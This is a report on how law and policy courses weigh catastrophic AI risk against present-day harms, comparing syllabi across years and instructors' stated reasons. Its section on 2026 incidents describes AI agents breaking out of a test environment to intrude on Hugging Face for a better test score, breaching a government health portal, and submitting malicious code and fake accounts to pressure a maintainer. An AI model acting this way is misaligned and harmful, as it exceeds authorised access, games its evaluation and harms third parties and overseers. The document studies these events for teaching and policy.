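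The same thing happens in individual sessions. At Stanford, the national security lecture is mostly about chips, competition and international institutions, and the readings on loss of control come in the first and last weeks. CERIS's *AI for policymakers*, a Belgian course, covers national power in module 7, the AI race and alliances in module 8, and long-term risks and safety debates in module 9, the last on its list. A French course on the geopolitics of AI, listed in ICP's *English courses*, departs even further from the expected pattern. Its readings include articles on internet access as a human right, rights-based regulation, and principles for public-sector algorithms, which would suit an administration course just as well.

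A course title with "security" or "geopolitics" in it is therefore weak evidence that students will study catastrophic risk, and a description that names biological threats is much stronger evidence. Courses differ even within the Harvard Kennedy School. Students in DPI-681 learn to apply generative AI to public problems, and one class built simulated callers to train emergency operators. Students in IGA-226 practise responding to threats that could cause mass harm. Both are electives in AI or technology policy, broadly understood, and a student with room for only one will leave with a very different idea of what governments need to worry about depending on which they choose.

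## How syllabi changed after 2023

The best way to find out whether teachers changed their emphasis after 2023 is to compare versions of the same course. New courses show that a subject has grown, but not whether existing teachers changed what they teach. Suppose ten courses each gave 5% of their sessions to catastrophic risk in 2022, and by 2026 two new seminars had been added that each gave it 60%. The average would rise from 5% to 14% even if the original ten courses stayed the same.

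An ideal pair of syllabi for comparison has the same course title, the same teacher and full reading lists from the same point in the term. Few published pairs meet all three conditions. Schools often post only a course description, which can stay the same for years while the readings change.

### The documents of 2023

Before 2023, a teacher who wanted to cover catastrophic AI risk could assign books and research papers but very few official texts. AI policy mostly meant something else. The AI week in MIT's *Foundations of Internet Policy* (2021), for example, dealt with machine learning in transport, consumer finance, medicine and hiring. Three documents from 2023 gave teachers something short and free to assign:

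- On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.
- On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" includes models that could evade human control through deception, and it told developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. It also covered civil rights, privacy and jobs.
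- On 1 and 2 November, 28 countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. It warns that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm, and it also mentions bias and privacy.

The statement and the declaration warn of a danger without explaining how it would come about, so students who read only these two learn that important people are worried but not why. The order is more useful to a law teacher because it contains definitions and duties.

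The dispute over whether to emphasise catastrophic risk or present-day harms was already visible in a speech Vice President Kamala Harris gave in London on 1 November 2023. She asked whether losing health cover because of a faulty algorithm is not existential for an older person. George Mason University's law school assigned the speech within months.

### George Mason's course from 2024 to 2026

Ferraro and Jaffer now teach together a course that listed only Jaffer in Spring 2024. It is the most informative comparison available because it has full reading lists for three consecutive years. The table sorts its 13 classes by main subject.

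| Main subject | Spring 2024 | Spring 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Intellectual property | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Present-day harms | 2 (one shared with cybersecurity) | 2 | 3 |
| Weapons, disinformation and, from 2025, cybersecurity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI in war | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| American regulation | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The EU's AI Act | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| International agreements and voluntary commitments | 2 | 1 | 0 |
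| AI in legal practice | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In 2024 Jaffer introduced extinction risk in the second class, assigning the Center for AI Safety's statement along with a congressional briefing and an article on the legal risks of chatbots. A later class covered nuclear and biological threats and disinformation. The readings for the class on international efforts were the Bletchley Declaration and four G7 documents. The next class covered companies' voluntary commitments to the White House, and its readings included Harris's speech.

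In Spring 2025, Ferraro and Jaffer kept the statement but merged the international material into a class called "Voluntary Instruments", which included the Bletchley Declaration, a UN resolution and two sets of principles for investors. They used the class this freed up to cover state laws. They also replaced the 2024 class on bias and job losses with one on product liability, discrimination and defamation, the first of two on "Alleged AI Harms". The term still ended with a class on legal practice, which included a *Financial Times* article on the changing role of in-house lawyers.

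By 2026 Ferraro and Jaffer had dropped the statement, the Bletchley Declaration and the whole class on voluntary instruments, as well as the class on legal practice and one of the two introductory classes. They used the three free classes to cover more intellectual property, present-day harms and American regulation. The added material on regulation included SB 53, California's frontier AI law.

One class each year covered weapons, but the reading on them shrank. In 2024 it included 24 pages of a State Department advisory report on arms control and 18 pages of a congressional report on AI in biology. In 2025 the teachers replaced both with 19 pages of a Homeland Security report, which they cut to 12 in 2026. They assigned the same sections of Biden's order alongside the reports every year. Some of the reduction may be ordinary trimming, since students in 2024 had to read all of a long Supreme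 Court opinion on Andy Warhol's prints, while the 2026 syllabus gives page ranges for nearly everything.

### Whether courts and legislatures explain the change

Lawsuits may have shifted the course towards present-day harms, while legislation may have brought frontier risk back as binding law. The court material supports the claim about lawsuits. Jaffer assigned two court opinions in 2024, and the teachers assigned two in 2025 and 11 in 2026. The number of complaints and briefs, which set out only one side's case, rose from one to five and then fell to two.

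Jaffer's syllabus followed individual lawsuits as they moved through the courts. The *New York Times* sued Microsoft and OpenAI on 27 December 2023, and the syllabus of 9 January 2024 already included the complaint. The 2025 class read an amended complaint and part of OpenAI's reply, and the 2026 class read 29 pages of the judge's ruling. In 2025 Jaffer also added the complaint in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host's defamation suit over false statements by ChatGPT. The 2026 class read the decision in OpenAI's favour.

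But seven of the 11 opinions in 2026 are about intellectual property and only four are about present-day harms. Litigation therefore seems to shift a course towards whatever people sue over, which in AI has often been copyright. If companies had been suing each other over stolen model weights, those cases might have brought catastrophic risk into the course.

The legislative half of the explanation is mostly one statute. When Ferraro and Jaffer planned Spring 2025, Governor Newsom had recently vetoed California's first frontier AI bill, so there was no state frontier law to assign. A year later there was one, and they assigned 13 pages of it. President Trump revoked the federal order on 20 January 2025, the day before the first Spring 2025 class, but parts of it remained on both later syllabi. In 2026 students also read Trump's replacement order, so they could compare the two approaches.

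A new statute did not necessarily deepen the teaching. On the five-question depth test, loss of control earns one point in 2026 for having a policy instrument, SB 53. It would probably have earned the same point in 2024, since Jaffer assigned the order's definition of models that could evade control and its reporting duties for their developers. The instrument's legal status changed, but the course still had no reading with a title indicating that it explained how a developer might lose control.

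The changes have other possible explanations. Ferraro joined as co-teacher in 2025, and Jaffer had already been assigning Ferraro's articles on chatbots and deepfakes, so the two "Alleged AI Harms" classes may reflect a new teacher's expertise. Ferraro's arrival can't explain the jump from two opinions to 11, because the same two people taught the course in 2025 and 2026. The change of president is harder to rule out. The Biden administration had negotiated the voluntary commitments and endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and teachers of current American policy might have dropped both after it left office, even without new court rulings.

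Suffolk University's law course divides its material in a similar way. Colarusso bases the trial simulations on real cases, which limits them to disputes that have already gone to court. The published goals for Fall 2026 include understanding the dangers and roots of algorithmic bias, but not frontier risk. Frontier risk entered the course in 2024 through a debate on a bill. Two similar law courses are too few to generalize from, and both depend on cases more than a policy course would.

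### Earlier and later versions in policy schools

Among policy schools, the University of Chicago's Harris School offers the longest comparison over time, because Jens Ludwig has taught a course on AI and public policy there since at least 2019. The course is mainly about using AI well, so it is a borderline case of a governance course. Ludwig (2019) promised a "functional, rather than mechanistic, understanding" of AI and had teams develop a start-up, a policy or a company project. Students also filled in checklists, one of which included a question about whether they should worry about bias.

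The aims had hardly changed five years later. Ludwig (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence for Public Policy*, used the same phrase and much of the same description, as had the Winter and Fall 2023 syllabi. No session in Fall 2024 covered catastrophic risk, and none of the three documents from 2023 was on the reading list. Language models were scheduled for the ninth and last week, with readings still to be announced. The University of Chicago's Winter 2027 listing for *Artificial Intelligence for Public Policy* still describes a course about finding good uses for AI.

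The 2024 course treated present-day harms more seriously than its description suggests. For the first meeting, students read a study of software that predicts reoffending and had to say whether it made them favor or oppose using algorithms in criminal justice. A later reading questioned a well-known finding that a sentencing tool was biased against Black defendants. The 2019 syllabus has no weekly reading list, so it is impossible to tell whether these readings were new. Either way, the course shows that a teacher with a settled purpose could continue past 2023 without adding a session on frontier risk.

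The school's older course on AI governance shows what the subject looked like before ChatGPT. *The Minds Behind the Machine* (Nikolich, 2021) is a ten-week syllabus for Winter 2022, with topics including hiring software, criminal sentencing, facial recognition and disinformation. The eighth week, "Assessing AI Safety, Risk and Regulation", covers the testing of autonomous vehicles, weapons and robots, and most of its readings are about auditing algorithms. A researcher searching old syllabi for "AI safety" could easily mistake this week for a session on loss of control.

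Nikolich included drug discovery in a week on "AI for Social Good". Two years later, Jaffer assigned a report on both the uses and the security risks of AI in biology. The technology was similar, but its potential to help people build weapons had made it a governance problem as well as a benefit.

Harris's later governance course, which Uhl taught in Spring 2025, includes long-term risk and superintelligence in its eighth week. Nikolich's and Uhl's courses are not a reliable before-and-after comparison, because they have different numbers, titles and teachers, and Uhl might have taught the same material in 2022. They show at most that one of the school's governance courses covered catastrophic risk by 2025.

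Biddle's (2026) syllabus for *AI Ethics & Policy*, at Georgia Tech's Carter School of Public Policy, changed in the opposite direction. The version posted in April 2026 for the Fall term listed the risks of AI as privacy harms, human rights violations, social injustice, alienation and, "according to some", human extinction. In the August version, Biddle put social injustice first, added threats to democracy, and dropped alienation. Biddle also dropped extinction, even though AI systems escaping control were in the news that summer. The new list ends with "and others", so extinction may still come up in class.

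At Columbia's School of International and Public Affairs, the Spring and Fall 2026 descriptions of Karen Kornbluh's AI policy seminar contain the same passage on what governments can regulate and what they have already tried. The seminar's content could still change a good deal without a change to the description, because its guest speakers work on current AI projects.

None of these policy courses shows the shift from declarations to court rulings that happened at George Mason, perhaps because policy teachers assign few rulings in the first place. The courses also show no general move towards catastrophic risk after 2023, but the evidence is too thin to rule one out, particularly since most pairs of syllabi are missing at least one full reading list.

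### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disclosed that the company's models had broken out of a test environment and into systems at Hugging Face. According to Vorys' *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Agent Escape and Attempted Intrusion of Hugging Face*, the models found and exploited an unknown security weakness, then targeted Hugging Face's live systems for information that would help them do better on the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of its own AI tools and contained it.

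Lawyers quickly turned the episode into questions for a class to debate. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation. OpenAI's staff started the test, but nothing in the public account suggests that they chose Hugging Face as a target. The models did choose it, but a model is not a person a court can convict. As Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in, and Congress may have to act. Other options include Federal Trade Commission rules and a new liability statute. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that existing law may give no clear answer.

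Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, raises a serious objection to the alarm over the breach. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) argues that the real lesson is how self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. A class that read Klonick's article, the technical accounts of the breach and one of the articles on hacking law would have a mechanism, evidence, a policy instrument and a counter-argument. Adding graded work would bring a session on loss of control to full marks on the depth test.

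In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, Information Age reported in November. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable. Students could examine who had a duty to notify whom, which is a familiar question in privacy law, so the incident is useful for introducing catastrophic risk in a course that is mostly about present-day harms.

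In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. Its staff had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and left internet access on, so a class would have to decide how much the result shows about the model in ordinary use. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall, which weakens the argument that the model thought the exercise was a game.

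By early December, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, which the newsletter Transformer compared. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The proposals would suit legislative debates like those at Suffolk, and the SAFE AI Act's liability clause directly addresses the gap that Sokhansanj describes. But none of them is law, so a teacher who builds several weeks of a course around one may have to rewrite that material by the summer.

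Universities have begun to discuss the incidents, though so far mostly outside published syllabi. Scholars at Harvard Law School's Rappaport Forum considered what the attack on Hugging Face reveals about how government should respond, according to Harvard Law Today's *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?* (2026). A public forum can be held within weeks of an event, while course listings usually take longer to change, but a forum doesn't show what students have to read.

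Peter Salib, who teaches AI law at the University of Houston, discussed the two companies' accounts of the breach on a podcast published in early September by Lawfare, a national security law site (Patja (2026), *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications*). He was teaching that term and may well have discussed the breach in class.

The public descriptions of Fall 2026 courses make little mention of the summer's incidents. Columbia's listing, captured three weeks after Altman's disclosure, doesn't mention it in the published passage. The LBJ School's *AI, Innovation, and Tech Policy* (2026), at the University of Texas, is about how AI will affect innovation across industries and how regulation should balance the trade-offs, and its description doesn't mention the incidents either. Teachers often write descriptions months before a term begins, so these omissions are weak evidence about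 what the classes cover. Lessig and Goldsmith had already taught Harvard's course on the "runaway threat", which Harvard Law Today covered, in Fall 2025, before the breach.

The first good test will probably come in January 2027, when many schools post their spring syllabi. George Mason's would be especially informative if the course runs again, because its teachers add new material quickly. The January 2024 syllabus included an article only three days old, so six months is enough time to add the July breach. Its placement will also matter, because a news article in the national security class would add a mention of loss of control, while a session on hacking law and developers' liability would make students work out who should be responsible when an AI system attacks without being told to.

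## Why instructors choose the emphasis they do

Syllabi show what teachers decided to cover but seldom why, and the main counts of AI courses measure only what schools offer. Johnson and Shen, in *Teaching Law and Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the online catalogues of 197 American law schools, and LawNext and Bloomberg Law later made their own counts. A survey could ask instructors which session they would drop if the term lost a week, which would reveal more than asking whether a topic is important. Without such data, the evidence on teachers' reasons comes from interviews, course descriptions and one recorded discussion. This evidence over-represents teachers who explain themselves in public, and some likely causes, such as a teacher's background or funding, must be inferred.

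On 30 September 2026, Daniel Solove of George Washington University discussed teaching AI law with Ryan Calo, Margaret Hu, Margot Kaminski, Paul Ohm and Alicia Solow-Niederman. He published edited excerpts two days later. None of the excerpts, which Solove chose, mentions catastrophic risk, though the full conversation may have. The speakers explain how they organise the subject, and present-day harms get most of the attention largely because of that organisation.

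### Stated reasons for teaching present-day harms

Law teachers need legal material, and Kaminski told the panel that she and her co-authors arranged their casebook around it. At Suffolk, Colarusso teaches through simulated cases and legislative debates, and tells students that they will have to act like lawyers as well as think like them. This kind of teaching works best with real disputes in which each side has an argument to make. Instructors can find many such disputes over present-day harms but so far very few over catastrophic risk.

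This explains the choice of cases well, but statutes on frontier models now exist too. Solow-Niederman's description of her course shows how the balance could change even if a teacher's aims stay the same. She compares the course to a stool whose three legs are the technology, the law as it is, and the law as it could or should be. Before California passed SB 53, an American teacher with this plan would have covered frontier risk mostly in the third part. Some of it now belongs in the second, because SB 53 is binding law. Solow-Niederman doesn't say how she divides the time, so we can't tell how much attention she gives to either group of risks.

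Teachers also mention the work their students will do. Salomé Viljoen of the University of Michigan told Michigan Law (2025) that she wants students to see AI "as something that lawyers are going to be regulating", rather than learn how to use it. Jason Schultz, interviewed by socialscience.international, puts more weight on using AI. He thinks most law students will need to supervise AI that does legal work, much as a senior lawyer supervises a junior one. If schools follow Schultz, practice skills will compete with catastrophic risks and present-day harms for class time.

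A course that prepares students for compliance jobs has a reason to cover frontier models, even though few graduates will ever advise a frontier developer. The chairs of the EU's code of practice expected only 5 to 15 providers to fall under its safety duties, so the career argument seems to favour present-day harms, but many more graduates will work for companies that buy AI from those providers. Hernandez (2026), in *What I learnt co-leading an AI Safety bootcamp*, argues that these customers can demand stricter contract terms and examine their suppliers more closely, provided that their lawyers understand where safety promises break down. The five-day bootcamp trained 19 senior legal, governance and risk professionals from 12 jurisdictions, and their work involved procurement and risk assessment. Preparing students for such work supports a class on vendors' safety claims more directly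 than one on human extinction.

Some scholars would put present harms first because they consider catastrophic risk too speculative. At a Harvard panel that Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute summarised, a speaker named Feldman said that people should address more immediate concerns before existential ones, and compared the fear of extinction to science fiction. Jonathan Zittrain said that arguments for existential risk are often general and depend on many contingencies. For example, if a disaster requires five steps, and each has an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is only about 3%. But that figure covers only one route to disaster, and a regulator would not ignore a 3% chance of mass death.

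Events have also weakened the claim that firm evidence exists only for present-day harms. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) points out that the AI systems that attacked Hugging Face and government websites in Australia and the United States were still in development or testing. It cites a news report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments had gone wrong, though that count doesn't measure how serious the incidents were. There is now good evidence that developers can fail to contain a model, but much weaker evidence that such a failure would kill many people. Evidence of present-day harm also varies in strength, since a complaint about biased hiring software, for example, is an allegation until somebody proves it.

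### Old problems under new names

Calo gave the panel a more fundamental reason for scepticism about AI courses, which is that he doubts AI raises different questions from other technologies. In 1996 the judge Frank Easterbrook compared internet law to a "law of the horse", arguing that students would learn more from general courses on property, contracts and torts than from collecting every case about horses. Calo answered that one can reject a law of the horse and still want animal law, and he considers technology the useful category. At an Internet Archive talk on his book *Law and Technology*, the host presented it as a consistent way to analyse technologies without chasing each new one.

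Solove's position is close to Calo's. He told the panel that the underlying technologies are decades old and that people discussed some of the same issues earlier in different terms. He also said that AI changes scale and power and creates new challenges for old laws. Calo's remarks on consumer protection show that old laws can still be useful, because Congress made the Federal Trade Commission's mandate open-ended enough to reach AI companies.

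These arguments are good reasons to teach discrimination, fraud and defamation through existing law, but weaker reasons to omit catastrophic risk, because governments already license, inspect or restrict older technologies such as nuclear power, aviation and biological research. A teacher who took Calo's doubt seriously could teach AI and weapons alongside the law on dangerous pathogens and ask whether the same controls would work.

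Loss of control is harder to fit into the older categories, though teachers have tried. A lawyer interviewed by the Harvard Gazette (2026) began teaching about AI agents eight years earlier, in a Harvard Law School reading group on autonomous vehicles, to get students thinking about harm from something that isn't human. The lawyer now compares agents to dogs and asks whether a given agent is more like a Pomeranian or a wolf. The comparison has a legal basis, because the common law generally holds the keeper of a wild animal liable for the harm it does even if the keeper was careful, but traditionally held a dog's owner strictly liable only if the owner knew the dog was dangerous. A class could debate which rule suits an agent that has already broken out of one test environment. The analogy fails when the agent can copy itself or behave differently under observation. The lawyer also called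 AI agents "a new class of thing" and said they aren't necessarily responsive to a court.

### Stated reasons for teaching frontier risk

Kevin Frazier gives the fullest explanation for teaching a course on catastrophic AI risk. On Open Casebook, he writes that AI poses "substantial, potentially existential risks" and that nobody knows when, how or why they will emerge. A headline about Lawrence Lessig and Jack Goldsmith's Harvard course similarly reads, "We don't know what the risks are". High stakes justify some teaching even when the probability is low or unknown. But they don't determine whether the subject should get two sessions or twelve, and the same argument would apply to pandemics and nuclear war, which most law students never study.

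As his second reason, Frazier argues that faster adoption of a technology leaves less time to write rules for it. By his figures, the telephone took nearly 70 years to reach 30% of the American public, television 25, the personal computer about 20, the internet around 15 and the mobile phone fewer than ten. ChatGPT had more than 100 million users two months after its launch.

The comparison exaggerates the acceleration. Frazier counts the telephone from its invention but ChatGPT from its release as a finished product, and compares a share of one country's population with a worldwide number of users. Adoption is also a better measure of exposure to present-day harms than of loss of control. A chatbot that deceives customers does more damage as more people use it, while the models that attacked Hugging Face caused trouble before anyone outside the company could use them. The lead-time argument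 is therefore stronger for frontier risk, because lawmakers can't count on slow public adoption to give them time to notice the danger.

Kolt (2024) makes a case for preparation that doesn't rely on adoption rates. He argued that proposals such as the EU's AI Act mainly addressed immediate risks, and offered five principles for regulating "algorithmic black swans", his term for rare and very harmful events caused by AI. The final Act and the later code of practice do cover systemic risks, so part of his criticism is out of date. His argument is about regulation, and applying it to courses takes a further step. A law student who takes a course in the second year of a three-year degree won't start work for more than a year, and probably won't draft important rules for several more. Teaching is therefore a slow response to a danger expected soon, but a reasonable one if the rules will need revision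 for decades. The Berkman Klein Center, in a notice about Harvard Law Today's coverage of the Lessig and Goldsmith course, wrote only that it is "not too early" to be concerned.

All of this assumes that law can change the outcome. Frazier writes that lawyers "can alter the trajectory of AI development". In *The Myth of Inevitability* (2026), an essay on AI safety, industry incentives and the role of law, Rubenstein writes that unless Congress acts, states have "a political opening — and a moral duty" to protect their citizens. In another piece, quoted in the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Call for State Regulation of AI*, Rubenstein argues that decentralised government is more resilient to institutional failure and to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator.

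Rubenstein's reasoning is about states, but it suggests a way to bring frontier risk into an ordinary law course. Students already learn when federal law overrides state law, known as preemption, and frontier AI gives them a current dispute on the subject. Frazier has argued the other side. A Lawfare podcast page from after the template lists an article in which he and Adam Thierer urge Congress to get serious about preemption, and another in which he warns that a backlash against technology could kill AI innovation "before it helps anyone". His template is therefore good evidence of why he designed that course, but a poor guide to what he would emphasise today.

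Another of Frazier's reasons is the shortage of trained lawyers. He writes that AI companies have attracted some of the best technical and legal minds, and that the people who write the rules need a community of the same quality. Interest has grown quickly since then. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), which encouraged Frazier's template under its former name, reports in its *Annual Report 2025* that its seasonal research fellowship received 9.5 times as many applications as in 2024. Applications are evidence of interest in the field rather than of unfilled jobs, so the increase suggests a shortage of training places more than a shortage of candidates.

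Governments may create more of those jobs. In Germany, interest groups want a national AI security institute to test frontier models and report regularly to the federal government, according to LawAI. Under their proposals, the institute would, like its British counterpart, cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and loss of control as well as cybersecurity. It would be separate from the regulators so that developers would trust it enough to cooperate. Testing models is mostly technical work, so probably only a few lawyers would be needed to settle what access the institute can demand and what it may tell a regulator.

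New statutes give instructors a reason to teach catastrophic risk however likely they think a catastrophe is, because someone has to interpret those statutes. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* examines whether developers must report an incident that caused no physical damage. On one reading of the Act's definition of a "serious incident", they don't have to. The European Commission's guidelines nevertheless count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. Students can argue about whether the Commission may read the definition so broadly, using the same methods they would use for a tax statute.

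Some instructors focus on the future of AI for reasons unrelated to safety. In the Spring 2026 syllabus for *AI and Legal Philosophy* at George Mason, Kieffaber calls where AI is going the "largest untapped reservoir in legal scholarship". Kieffaber expects a radically new form of public and private government and wants students to help design it. This subject is close to power concentration, but the course overview presents the change as a founding moment rather than a disaster to prevent.

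### Reasons for presenting the views as rivals

The AI Triad course at Harvard avoids choosing one emphasis. On the Berkman Klein Center page, its teachers say they do this because "vastly different foundational premises" divide thinking about AI, including different moral commitments, professional priorities, tolerance for risk, and beliefs about how far AI can go. Zittrain moderated a public conversation among the camps, which the center said was meant to bring those premises to the surface. The speakers were Jason Crawford of the Roots of Progress Institute, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

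The claim about premises is partly right. Someone who expects AI to resemble earlier technologies will read a forecast of runaway AI differently from someone who doesn't. But people with different premises can still want the same law. A skeptic might support incident reporting to help consumers, and a safetyist to catch early signs of loss of control. The organisers of the public conversation also asked where the camps' goals might align. A course that gives each camp its own weeks could make the camps seem to disagree more than they do.

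The format also affects emphasis. If the three camps got equal time in a 13-session course, safetyists would have just over four sessions, far more than catastrophic risk gets in most general courses. Guests in the class represented all three camps, but the accompanying speaker series wasn't evenly divided. Of its five listed talks, one was on tort law and catastrophic risk and another was on litigation for safe AI, while no title clearly indicated a skeptic's view.

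Even the names for different views of AI risk can bias the discussion. Harvard Law School's *Are you an AI idealist, alarmist, or skeptic?* offers readers the label "alarmist," which few people who worry about catastrophe would choose for themselves.

### Teachers' backgrounds

Teachers with careers in privacy law tend to emphasise privacy, although none in these sources says that their career led them to do so. Solove hosts the AI law discussion on the website of a company that sells privacy training. Solove and Solow-Niederman also appeared in a video in which eight law professors discussed teaching privacy law, according to TeachPrivacy. Viljoen planned a course that combines digital governance with privacy. Teachers with this experience already have cases, exam questions and lecture notes that they can adapt to AI.

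Legal practice may also influence what instructors emphasise. Odom and Harper, the practising lawyers who teach Florida State's seminar, worked together on high-stakes litigation, according to Florida State University's *Preparing the Next Generation for AI and the Law*. Their course pays particular attention to risks for clients.

Lessig represented some of the AI company employees who sought a "right to warn" the public about AI dangers, and discussed their open letter with Frazier on Lawfare in 2024. A year later, Lessig and Goldsmith were teaching a course on the "runaway threat". Lessig's clients may have influenced the course, but prior concern about AI could explain both the representation and the course. An instructor's background is an unreliable guide to course emphasis, as the outline of Peter Salib's general course at Houston shows.

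### Books, time and technical confidence

When Florida State's seminar began in Spring 2024, its teachers had no casebook. Solow-Niederman started with only a table of contents that Ohm had put online. The casebook by Kaminski, Ohm and Selbst will have taken several years to get from manuscript to print, so it will lag behind new laws and incidents and probably favours subjects with settled cases. But this lag can't explain the emphasis of the early courses, because their teachers chose their own readings and could have included more on catastrophe.

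Preparation time probably matters more, though this is also an inference. In *AI Governance in Higher Education*, Weuts, Bleher and colleagues (2025) name institutional inertia and a lack of faculty training and resources as obstacles to teaching AI ethics. They add that technology and regulation change faster than universities can revise their curricula, and that there is little solid evidence on which teaching methods work. They draw on earlier literature rather than a new survey of teachers. These obstacles make it safer to reuse last year's session on discrimination than to prepare a new one on how a model behaves in safety tests.

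Teaching catastrophic risk also takes technical confidence. Kaminski and colleagues put technology primers throughout their casebook, and Frazier admits that everyone, including the professors, is still learning. A judge's opinion on a hiring tool usually explains as much of the software as the class needs, but a report on whether a model hides its abilities from testers doesn't, and a teacher who misreads it may mislead the class. Hernandez's bootcamp needed five full days to cover training, evaluations, agents and safeguards with experienced professionals, and few law teachers could spare that much time for one topic. Technical skill doesn't guarantee attention to frontier risk, however. At Florida, for example, Nguyen's students use their Python skills in homework and a group project that teach them how AI works.

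*AI Governance in Higher Education* also suggests a way to reduce the preparation. Weuts and colleagues sort AI failures into flaws in data, goals, generalisation from training, human use and oversight. Biased data belongs in the first group, and an agent that exploits its monitors belongs in the last. A teacher could explain this scheme once, then use it for hiring software in week 3 and loss of control in week 10.

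### Grants and fellowships

Money could influence emphasis through grants that pay for teachers' time to design new courses, fellowships that bring young scholars into the field before their first teaching job, and funded events that give classes speakers they could not otherwise get. LawAI describes building the field through fellowships and events as one of its three core activities. In 2025 its staff grew from 20 to 28, and its three flagship events had more than 200 participants. At Harvard, the AI Safety Student Team (AISST) and a law students' AI association co-sponsored the speaker series connected with the Triad course, according to Encode's *AI Policy at the Frontier*. Such sponsorship makes it easier to hear from people who work on frontier risk, but it doesn't show that anyone paid for a place on the syllabus.

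Frazier's career shows how hard it is to separate the effects of money and conviction. In 2024 he held a Tarbell fellowship at Lawfare. By September 2025 he was AI Innovation and Law Fellow at the University of Texas, where he discussed the "silos and incentives" of academic life on the podcast *The Ivory Tower and AI* (Frazier, Hurwitz and Chilson, 2025). His published concerns moved towards innovation over the same period. The posts may have changed his interests, or he may have sought posts that suited them.

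Commercial interests also exist on the present-day harms side. Visitors to Solove's site fill in a form to watch the discussion on teaching AI law, and the form includes the company's request to contact them about their privacy training needs. Nothing suggests that this affected what the panellists said, but critics who examine the funding behind frontier courses should apply the same scrutiny to courses on privacy and compliance.

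LawAI's surge in applications would allow a better test. If some applicants narrowly miss a fellowship and later teach AI law, a researcher could compare their syllabi with those of fellows who narrowly got in. The two groups would start with similar interests, so a lasting difference in emphasis would be evidence that the fellowship caused it.

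## What students and faculty object to in each framing

Critics of teaching catastrophic risk object to its funding. They also say that the subject is speculative, draws attention away from people AI already harms, and repeats AI companies' claims about their own importance. Others object that a course mainly about present-day harms prepares students for outdated statutes and leaves frontier risk to student clubs and outside programmes.

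Nearly all these objections come from the public debate about AI risk, and few critics have applied them to a course. The best-documented case, at Stanford, involves a first-year class and a student-led seminar, neither of which was a law or policy course. A scholar who thinks newspapers write too much about extinction may still want future regulators to study it, so an objection to the public debate does not by itself count against a syllabus.

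### The distraction argument

Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, made an early version of this argument on 15 May, after Geoffrey Hinton warned about AI's dangers. They urged people to recognise science fiction presented as science and to concentrate on today's problems, which experts had been describing for years. Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply published the next day, argued more narrowly that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. It said that the pandemic was still going on and the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, so the signatories needed to show that extinction from AI was equally pressing.

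The best-known version of the objection that talk of catastrophic risk distracts from present harms appeared in late June in a *Nature* editorial, which AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* reproduces in part. The ethicists quoted in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* also blamed reporters for inviting predictions of catastrophe. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, published in 2025, concedes more. It advises policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent risks but also to understand the existential threat. A teacher could apply this advice by holding one or two good sessions on catastrophic risk.

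Applied to a course, the argument has four premises:

1. A semester has a fixed number of hours.
2. Attention to catastrophic risk comes at the expense of attention to present-day harms.
3. Present-day harms have a better claim to that attention, because they are documented and have victims now.
4. What students neglect in the course, they will neglect at work.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the second premise as a claim about public concern. The researchers ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in study 2, and 4,800 Americans in study 3. Nobody took part twice, and the researchers balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

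Each treatment group read five headlines with their opening text on one topic: AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. Only study 3 used all three measures.

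The table shows how reading the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted P values correct for testing many hypotheses at once, and values below 0.05 conventionally count as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
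| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
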